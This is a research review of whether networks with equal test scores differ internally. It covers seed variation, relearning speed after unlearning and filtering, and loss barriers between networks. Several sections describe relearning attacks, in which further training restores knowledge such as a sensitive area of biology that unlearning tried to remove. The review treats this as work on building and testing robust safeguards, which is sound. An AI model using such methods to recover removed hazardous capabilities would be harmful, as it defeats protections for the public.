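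D'Amour and colleagues distinguish training data that reward a shortcut from data on which different strategies score equally well. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they think are cancerous. A model that uses the marks will score better on such photographs, so every training run is likely to learn this shortcut. When different strategies score equally well, runs that differ only in random seed can learn different ones.

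To look for such differences, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers from different seeds. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. High accuracy on one type of damaged image also didn't reliably predict high accuracy on another, so it would be misleading to call one of these networks more robust without naming the type of damage.

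On some stress tests, the networks' average scores barely differed. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, the standard deviation of the scores was only 0.2 points. Yet two networks disagreed on about 51% of these photographs, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same types of object. Part of the increase is unavoidable, because the networks made many more mistakes on ObjectNet and two networks can disagree only when at least one is wrong. But D'Amour and colleagues found that the scores varied more than they would if the mistakes had been distributed among the networks at random.

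### Searching for inputs that divide two models

HANS was useful because its designers had guessed which shortcuts models might learn. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, needed no such guess. They searched for images that two networks confidently put in different classes.

Suppose they want an image x that network A recognizes as a 7 and network B as a 3. If p_A(7) is the probability that A assigns to the presence of a 7, the image's score is

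c(x) = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}.

The score is high only if all four numbers are high. For example, if A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.1 for a 3, and B gives 0.8 for a 3 and 0.05 for a 7, the four numbers are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, so the score is 0.8, the lowest of the four. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the score fastest. Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75.

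One study compared nine models that recognize handwritten digits. Some were ordinary classifiers, which learn only to assign labels. Others were generative models, which learn what the images of each class look like and choose the class that best explains a new image. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 images on which the models disagreed and 100 ordinary ones.

When the search set two ordinary classifiers against each other, the resulting image usually looked like meaningless texture to people, even though both networks confidently classified it as a digit. When it set an ordinary classifier against a generative model, people nearly always saw the generative model's digit. Over all 820 images, a generative model with a separate network for each digit best predicted people's ratings. Giving an ordinary classifier ten separate networks did not make it more humanlike,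 so having separate networks does not by itself explain the generative model's advantage.

On the ordinary digits, the ranking reversed, and the classifiers predicted people's ratings better than the generative models did. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. A second experiment, with seven models of small color photographs, gave a similar overall result. The best model in that experiment combined both types of training, but on the divisive images alone it was not significantly better than classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks.

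If two models disagree about an image, they compute different functions, and at least one of them must be wrong about it. But the disagreement is weak evidence that they use different algorithms, because a search over all possible images might also find disagreements between two networks that differ only in their random seed. Golan and colleagues trained only one network for each model, so they had no baseline for how much such networks disagree. A search that finds no disagreement doesn't prove that two models compute the same function, because it can miss images on which they differ.

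### Do behavior, dynamics and weights vary together?

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks that respond very differently to stress also have very different mechanisms. They measured three kinds of variation separately in 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their internal activity back into themselves. The four training tasks included remembering the last signal on each of several channels and comparing two pulses separated by a delay. The researchers stopped training each network soon after it reached a set error, so networks trained on the same task had similar scores.

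They measured variation in behavior by doubling the length of the trials, or of the delay in the two-pulse task, and calculating the standard deviation of the networks' errors.

To compare dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to each network that predicts how its activity changes from one step to the next. If A_x and A_y are the rules for two networks, the distance between them is

min over C of ‖A_x − C A_y C⁻¹‖,

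where C can be any rotation or reflection. To compare the weights W₁ and W₂ of the recurrent connections, they used

min over P of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖,

where P reorders the neurons.

They then changed one aspect of the tasks, networks or training at a time. In the table, "feature learning" means how much training reshapes a network's internal activity instead of relying on the random patterns the network started with.

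| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behavior on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty that simplifies the weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike on the task they had learned, but made their errors on longer trials more varied. Huang and colleagues suspect that these networks fitted the training trials too closely. Whatever the cause, widely varying responses to unusual inputs do not show that the networks' normal dynamics also vary widely.

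The results for weights are harder to interpret. The distance corrects for the order of the neurons, but harmless sign flips, which tanh allows, would still count as differences. The distance also grows if all the weights grow, even if their pattern stays the same. Some of the increase under stronger feature learning could therefore be trivial. The behavioral measure can miss differences, because two networks can have the same total error on longer trials but make different mistakes.

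Comparing networks trained from different seeds may also understate how many mechanisms are possible. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalized each new one if its activity could be predicted from that of earlier networks. This produced solutions whose dynamics differed from those found by ordinary training, and some did better on difficult, unfamiliar trials. Networks from many seeds may therefore work alike because training tends to find similar solutions, even when the task allows others.

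### Language models trained from different seeds

The 100 BERTs had the same pretraining, and researchers have since repeated pretraining itself, mostly with small models. In one such project, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 new versions of the Pythia language models. With the originals, this gave ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Apart from two unusual runs, models of the same size had similar accuracy. Their agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. This statistic corrects for chance:

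κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of questions on which two models agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. If chance alone would produce agreement on 25% of questions, a kappa of 0.5 means that the models agree on 62.5%.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that Pythia models trained from different seeds assign to the next word or part of a word. For a period early in training, the models became less alike even though they were all improving. The larger models later became more alike again, but the smallest did not. Predictions differed most for rare words and for content words such as nouns and verbs. An average over ordinary text can hide these differences because ordinary text is full of common words.

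Size also affects whether a model learns some abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 language models to random values, then trained the models further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. Among 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, one group scored near zero because it never learned to give a valid answer, and another scored at or above chance. Versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same data consistently scored around or above chance.

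In a few cases, researchers have traced differences like these to something inside the models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Pythia models could continue a repeated sequence. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, at different points in training, but some of the smaller models never did. The ability appeared suddenly, along with patterns of attention to the previous word and to the earlier copy. Copying the patterns of 16 attention heads from a later snapshot into one from just before the change recovered most of the ability. This is good evidence that the earlier snapshot lacked the ability because it lacked these patterns. However, the researchers selected the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt, and they compared two moments in one run rather than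 two seeds.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, compared seeds more directly. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities. The models' final errors were all within a 5% band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines connecting cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world. Most models learned this task well, but their accuracy on questions that mixed the two regions ranged from 7% to 50%.

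To find the cause, Yang and Park took two models that did poorly on mixed questions and trained their internal activity to match that of a model that did well. This raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the better model's outputs instead left accuracy at 7%, although their outputs became more similar to that model's. The difference in accuracy is therefore due at least partly to the models' internal maps of the cities. In Pythia-160m, copying internal activity between seeds raised accuracy from 26% to 40% on unfamiliar questions that combine two facts.

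There is less evidence for larger models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds of a large fine-tuned model because of the cost. The closest match to the BERT experiment is in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), in which Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters three times each on 128 sentence pairs. The table gives the average accuracy and the spread between runs for their two largest models and for a repetition of the BERT result in *UNMASK* (2026). The HANS scores include the examples on which the shortcuts work.

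| Model | Standard test | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.6% ± 0.2 | 52.4% ± 1.7 |
| OPT-30B | 96.1% ± 0.1 | 58.8% ± 5.6 |
| OLMo2-32B | 98.0% ± 0.1 | 66.7% ± 2.6 |

The larger models do better on HANS, but their runs still differ far more there than on the standard test. The small training set may have added to the variation, and three runs give only a rough estimate of it.

Scores on broader tests vary less. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-14B on mathematics with three seeds. After training, the standard deviation across seeds was 1.0 point on one mathematics test and at most 2.5 points on tests of other subjects and skills. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three language models with 3 billion parameters. On a grammar test, however,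 a change to the training method appeared harmful with one seed and helpful with another.

Fairly large models with similar scores can therefore still behave differently, as older work found, but they may not vary as widely as the BERTs did. Broad tests also mix many kinds of question, so they could miss a difference in one specific shortcut. None of these experiments covers models as large as today's leading ones.

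### From a pattern of errors to a mechanism

Researchers often infer a mechanism from a stress test. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), for instance, treats a poor HANS score as a sign that a model probably uses the shortcuts HANS was built to detect. Different scores on a stress test prove that two models were equivalent only on the first set of inputs, but they are less clear evidence of how the models work.

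A large difference in accuracy can come from a small internal difference. Suppose two models compute the same score for whether one sentence implies another. The score is 0.9 for ordinary pairs where it does, 0.1 for those where it does not, and 0.5 for every pair with the subject and object swapped. One model answers "implies" above a cutoff of 0.45, the other above 0.55. Both are always right on ordinary pairs, but on swapped pairs, where the correct answer is "does not imply", the first is always wrong and the second is always right.

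Examining the models' probabilities, not just their answers, would show whether a split is only an effect of a cutoff. Zhao and colleagues did this for their Qwen models and still found two separate groups, so the cutoff alone did not cause the split. But the scores do not show what the models in either group are doing.

Models that make the same errors may still work differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of language models with high overall accuracy tend to choose the same wrong answer more often than less accurate pairs do when both models get a question wrong. The accurate models may share a mechanism, but different mechanisms may also lead to some of the same wrong answers.

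The HANS results show how a set of related examples can rule out some explanations. One possible explanation is the overlap rule, which answers "implies" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. Another is the first-noun rule, which also requires both sentences to start with the same noun. The table shows whether each rule gives the right answer on three kinds of example, ignoring small changes in verb form.

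| Example | Overlap rule | First-noun rule | Accuracy of the 100 BERTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor visited lawyer → lawyer visited doctor (false) | wrong | right | 0–66% |
| Senators were helped by managers → senators helped managers (false) | wrong | wrong | 0–4% |
| Authors were supported by tourists → tourists supported authors (true) | right | wrong | 99–100% |

The second row alone cannot distinguish the rules, because both rules fail on it. The third row rules out the first-noun rule for passive sentences in all 100 models. The two rows for passive sentences fit the overlap rule almost perfectly, but the first row shows that some models do something else with active sentences. The evidence comes from both successes and failures, including successes that would not happen if a rival explanation were true.

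It still does not prove that the models check for overlapping words. They might answer "implies" for any passive sentence with familiar words, or follow some rule nobody has thought of. Testing new structures for which the remaining explanations predict different answers would be more useful than adding thousands of sentences with the same structure, which would not help much.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) uses this approach to explain why language models can still answer some questions without information that people would need. A model might have memorized the question, or it might rely on a remaining cue, such as a negative word. If it relies on cues, it should also be able to answer new questions that contain them, and it should lose this ability when the cue words are removed. All eight language models tested showed the same shortcut pattern on newly written questions, which they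 could not have memorized.

A mechanism inferred from one test should also predict results on others. Boglioni and colleagues checked whether a model that did better than expected on one unusual test also did so on another, after accounting for its score on the standard test. Over the course of fine-tuning, the adjusted scores on two tests rose and fell together for some models and moved in opposite directions for others. A good HANS score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a generally better way to compare sentences.

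The strongest support comes from intervening on the proposed mechanism. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) first used a model's answers to identify likely algorithms, such as copying an earlier answer or recognizing an element that leaves others unchanged. The researchers then copied internal activity from one prompt to another to find the parts of the model that carry out each algorithm. Yang and Park's experiment gives more direct evidence about differences between models, because copying the proposed internal difference from one model to another also transferred part of the difference in behavior.

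## Further training as a test of hidden differences

A language model that fails to answer a question may never have learned the answer, or later training may have taught it to stop giving it. The model's outputs can look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers fine-tune the model on examples of the missing ability and measure how quickly it learns. A model that still stores most of what it needs should learn faster than one that starts with nothing.

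Most of the evidence comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Anyone can further train a model whose weights are public, so unlearning researchers want to know whether the knowledge is really gone.

### Imitating a model that never learned

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built a case in which they knew what each model had learned. In the first of their two settings, the ability in question was predicting Korean text. They trained a reference model with 100 million parameters on about a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on the English alone.

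They then trained the reference model further, until its outputs matched the oracle's on Korean text as well as English. For comparison, they trained a model with random starting weights to match the oracle on the same mixture of text. This kind of imitation is known as distillation, and the imitating model is the student. If the oracle gives the next token y a probability p(y) and the student gives it q(y), the training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence

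Σ_y p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

which is zero only if all the probabilities are equal. The divergence approached zero for both students, so on this text they behaved almost exactly like a model that had never learned Korean.

Finally, Lee and colleagues trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They repeated this with ten learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step, and used the best result at each point.

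| Model | Earlier training | Speed of learning Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | English | slow |
| Matched reference model | English and Korean, then imitating the oracle | fast |
| Random student | imitating the oracle only | about the same as the oracle |

The matched reference model also learned faster than the other two at every learning rate. The second setting, which used models with 300 million parameters, showed the same pattern. In that setting, the reference model had learned all four arithmetic operations, while the oracle had learned only addition and subtraction.

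The test measures how quickly a model learns an ability, but a model can learn one in 500 steps without having hidden it. A blog post about *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports that even the oracle reached about 50% on multiplication and division after the same training.

Another experiment varied how much of the old weights survived. Lee and colleagues took models that an unlearning method had already made bad at the unwanted task, and replaced their weights θ with

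(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise and β sets its scale. They then retrained each damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. The larger α was, the more slowly the model relearned the unwanted ability. This is good evidence that the advantage lies in the old weights, although models with a larger α also needed more retraining, which could have contributed.

### What the random student controls for

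The random student shows that imitating the oracle does not by itself make a model learn Korean quickly. Exposure to Korean cannot explain the difference, because both students processed Korean text while learning to match the oracle. Only the reference model had learned to predict Korean well.

But the reference model had a head start of two billion tokens of ordinary training, and training on two languages might prepare a network to learn any third language. A closer control would start with a model trained on English and Turkish, match it to the English-only oracle, and then train it on Korean. If it learned Korean just as fast, the speed would reflect general preparation rather than stored Korean.

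A second objection is that the outputs matched closely but not exactly. If the oracle gives a token a probability of 1% and the student gives it 2%, with the rest on one other token, the divergence is only about 0.003. Such small differences could reveal hidden knowledge to someone who looked for them, and may even pass it on to a model that imitates the outputs. The team's blog post describes a small model they had trained not to tell stories involving trees. A new student that imitated its outputs could still easily relearn to tell them, which would not have happened if the team had filtered such stories out of the training data.

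Exact equality would not remove the problem, however. Consider the network y = w₂w₁x again. If w₂ is 0, it outputs zero for every input, whatever w₁ is. Suppose new examples require y = 6x. With a loss of ½(w₁w₂ − 6)² at x = 1 and a learning rate η, one small training step changes the product w₁w₂ by about

η(w₁² + w₂²)(6 − w₁w₂).

The change is 216η if w₁ is 6, and 0.06η if w₁ is 0.1. The two networks give the same output for every input, but one of them learns 3,600 times as fast at first.

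This example also shows why relearning speed is hard to interpret. The faster network may have stored the answer, or it may only have a large weight. The pairs (1, 6) and (2, 3) differ only by rescaling, yet if the target changes from 6 to 7, the first pair initially learns 37/13, or about 2.8, times as fast. Raising the learning rate for the slower network would cancel either advantage. The experiment's search over ten learning rates therefore matters, because the matched reference model kept its advantage when each model used its best rate. However, a single learning rate cannot correct for differences in scale between layers.

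Even if the matched reference model stores Korean, it does not necessarily use a different algorithm for anything it currently does. It might still compute good Korean predictions that a later layer spoils, or it might have kept only some useful parts, such as the ability to recognize common Korean word endings. Relearning speed does not distinguish these possibilities or show whether the model and the oracle process English in the same way.

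### Larger models with filtered training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, made a similar comparison with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and others after filtering out documents about a sensitive area of biology. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. They also applied circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal activity on an unwanted topic, to the unfiltered model. Filtering and circuit breaking both lowered scores on questions about the topic and had little effect on other abilities.

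The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what existing methods applied after training could withstand.

Training on unrelated text gave a more telling comparison, because such text could hardly teach the missing facts. The models with circuit breaking still regained their knowledge quickly, while the filtered models did not improve. A model might relearn quickly from relevant text for several reasons, but knowledge that returns after training on unrelated text was almost certainly in the weights already.

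The filtered models also answered questions on the topic well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so they could still read and use technical text. The difference that further training revealed was mainly that they had not stored certain facts.

This study is a less direct test of hidden differences than the oracle experiment, because the researchers did not match the outputs of the filtered models to those of the models with circuit breaking. Scores can also rise for reasons other than knowledge. On the original multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest answer gives 46%, while guessing gives 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used a subset of questions that other models could not answer from the choices alone, and also used a format that scores each answer separately.

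### Why some models relearn slowly

Other studies have found the same contrast between unlearning and filtering, but its size varies. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model treated with the unlearning method RMU took at most 50 steps to return to the level of an unfiltered model, while a strictly filtered model took 350. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that, at 1.8 billion parameters, relearning the topic took 13 times as much training after filtering out individual tokens as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after filtering out whole documents. A ratio as small as 1.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how much relearning speed varies between training runs.

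*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports the result closest to the oracle experiment. It compared two unlearning methods at points where the models had nearly identical accuracy on the unwanted material, and after further training their accuracies differed. Both models had once learned the material, so further training can also distinguish models with similar histories.

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) measured variation between runs in image classifiers. They trained ten networks from scratch without one class of images, and used several unlearning methods to remove the class from networks that had learned it. They then fine-tuned the networks on five images of the class until the networks recognized at least 90% of new images of it. The table includes four methods that had reduced accuracy on the class to almost zero.

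| Network | Runs that recovered | Passes through the data | Accuracy on other classes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| Unlearned with SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| Unlearned with POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | not applicable |

The results for SSD and POUR-D fit the idea that a network learns something faster if it has learned it before. SCRUB's recovery is poor evidence of memory, even though it looks like the clearest case of hidden knowledge. Its networks ended up with no accuracy on any other class, and a network that assigned every image to the forgotten class would get the same scores. The three Amnesiac networks had certainly learned the class, yet none of them recovered in the time allowed, so slow recovery doesn't prove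 that a network never learned the class.

Glarou and Jaggi reported an even larger exception in *DETER* (November 2026). They removed the most medical fifth of a body of text and trained language models on the rest. For some models, they also paused training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical research text each model had to train on to predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

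At about a billion parameters, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens and the suppressed model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many, although the two were almost equally good at predicting general text. For the smallest models, with 113 million parameters, the ratio was only 3. A model can therefore be slower to learn a subject than one whose training data simply left it out. Neither model had learned medicine in the normal way, so the 20-fold difference is probably due to how easily their weights could change in the required direction rather than how much medicine they stored.

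Relearning speed can also be judged only against a comparison model in the same experiment. The filtered model in *DETER* needed 0.10 million tokens to catch up with an unfiltered one, while the filtered model in *Beyond Data Filtering* needed about 92 million, but the two experiments used different models, topics and texts.

General damage can slow relearning too. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a random or destructive change to the weights can look like thorough removal, because it moves the model far from where it started. One way to check for this is to compare models that are equally good at everything else. *Beyond Data Filtering* did this by stopping the training of some filtered models early, so that their general performance was as poor as that of the model under test.

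The training text and method also affect how much forgotten material returns. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), text that resembled the forgotten material in sentence structure restored more of it than text on the same topic did. Updating a small set of added weights also restored more than updating all the model's weights. A comparison between two models should therefore use the same text and method for both, and ideally several of each.

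Finally, unlearned knowledge is not always easy to recover. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning. Forgetting that occurred before the model's general loss had risen by 0.1% mostly survived the fine-tuning, while later forgetting was usually reversible. A model that really has lost some knowledge may relearn it at the same speed as a model that never had it, so the test can at best reveal what a model contains now, not what it once contained.

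### Straight lines between networks

Researchers can also compare two trained networks by testing blends of their weights, without any further training. If θ_A and θ_B are the two lists of weights, the blends on the straight line between them are

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B,

with α between 0 and 1. If the loss L, which measures prediction error, is higher along the way than at the ends, there is a loss barrier. Its height is the largest value of

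L(θ_α) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)].

For example, if both networks have a loss of 0.5 and the halfway blend has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is at least 0.4 high.

A barrier can appear even between two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. Suppose both compute |x| as σ(x) + σ(−x). In the first network, the top neuron has an incoming weight of 1 and the bottom neuron has −1, and in the second network these are swapped. Averaging the two networks' weights makes both incoming weights 0, so the blend outputs 0 for every x. At x = 2 its squared error is 4, while both original networks have an error of 0. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's removes the barrier.

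Two networks can also rely on different cues with no barrier between them. For example, model C lies halfway between toy models A and B. It averages their two cues and, like them, is always right when the cues agree. A barrier is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a difference in mechanism.

### Classifiers that follow different rules

Barriers are easier to interpret if the networks share a starting point. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied the BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. They compared the five best and five worst models on the HANS examples where word overlap is misleading. On ordinary sentence pairs, the lines between good and bad models crossed clear barriers, while models within each group were well connected.

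To group the models without HANS, they measured the *convexity gap*, the highest barrier on any part of the line. It can catch a bump that the simple barrier height misses. For example, if the loss along a line is 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, it never rises above the ends, but there is a bump of 0.1 between the two low points.

The models fell into two clusters. Those in the smaller one mostly treated a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger one used sentence structure, though often through a different shortcut. A model's position relative to the clusters predicted its HANS accuracy much better than the sharpness of the loss around it did. Duplicate-question classifiers also formed clusters that matched how they handled changes in word order. In that task, models near the edge of a cluster sometimes drifted toward the other cluster during training, but models near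 the center became more firmly separated from it.

Reordered neurons probably don't explain the barriers, because models that start from the same weights should keep their neurons in roughly the same order. The barriers also appeared on ordinary data, so they revealed the division without unusual inputs. However, accuracy on ordinary data differed significantly between the clusters, so the outputs already contained some evidence of the division. Grouping the models by the plain distance between their weights also gave similar clusters, so it is unclear how much the barriers show beyond the fact that the models ended up far apart.

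### Testing the link between barriers and cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a small box to photographs so that its position indicated the class. They trained one network on these images and another on images without boxes. The first relied on the box, and the second on the rest of the photograph. A curved path of low loss connected the two networks, but a straight one did not, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to align the two networks.

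They propose that two networks must use different mechanisms if no straight path of low loss connects them, even after allowing for reordering and similar symmetries. They proved this only for a simplified network with one hidden layer. For larger networks it is a conjecture supported by experiments. Their definition of a mechanism also does not capture a network's full computation. It treats two networks as similar if the same changes to the input, such as moving the box, leave their performance intact, so two different algorithms that use the same cues would count as one mechanism.

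To test the link, researchers fine-tuned a network on 2,500 images without boxes, after it had been trained on images of which 60% had a box. In a second version, they added two terms to the training objective. One creates a barrier between the old and new weights, and the other pushes the network to represent images with and without boxes alike.

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added terms |
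|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the correct place | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Correct box, random photograph | 83.4% | 8.8% |

The two networks are almost equally accurate on images without a box. When a box is present, the first network still follows it, even if the photograph shows something else, while the second ignores it. In related experiments, networks that stayed connected to their original weights after fine-tuning usually kept relying on the box. Large learning rates tended to create a barrier between the original and fine-tuned weights, and also to end the reliance on the box. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore make a network perform well on new data while it still relies on the old cue whenever that cue returns.

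This is fairly strong evidence that crossing a barrier and changing cues go together, but it does not show that the barrier alone causes the change, since Lubana and colleagues found that both added terms were important. The alignment of neurons may also be imperfect. A layer has too many possible orderings to try them all, so a barrier that remains after alignment could mean the method missed a better ordering.

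When two networks start from independent random weights, the first explanation to rule out for a barrier between them is that their neurons are ordered differently. A barrier is convincing evidence of different mechanisms if it remains after a good alignment and is clearly higher than the barriers between networks known to follow the same rule. Even then, finding out what the difference is usually requires a test with altered inputs.

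Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, applied this idea to unlearning by blending unlearned language models with models retrained without the unwanted data. For most unlearning methods, measures of forgetting did not change smoothly along the line between the two models, even when both were about equally useful for other tasks. Only NPO gave a smooth path. Cheng and Amiri conclude that most unlearning methods reach similar behavior through different mechanisms than retraining does. This agrees with the relearning experiments, but it depends on the same conjecture. If the models did not share a starting point, differences in the order of their neurons could also prevent a smooth path.

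They also found large differences between models that a smooth path does connect. Along one such path between two models unlearned with RMU, scores on both the forgotten and the retained material hardly changed, but a measure of how much the models reveal about their training data varied between −100 and +100.
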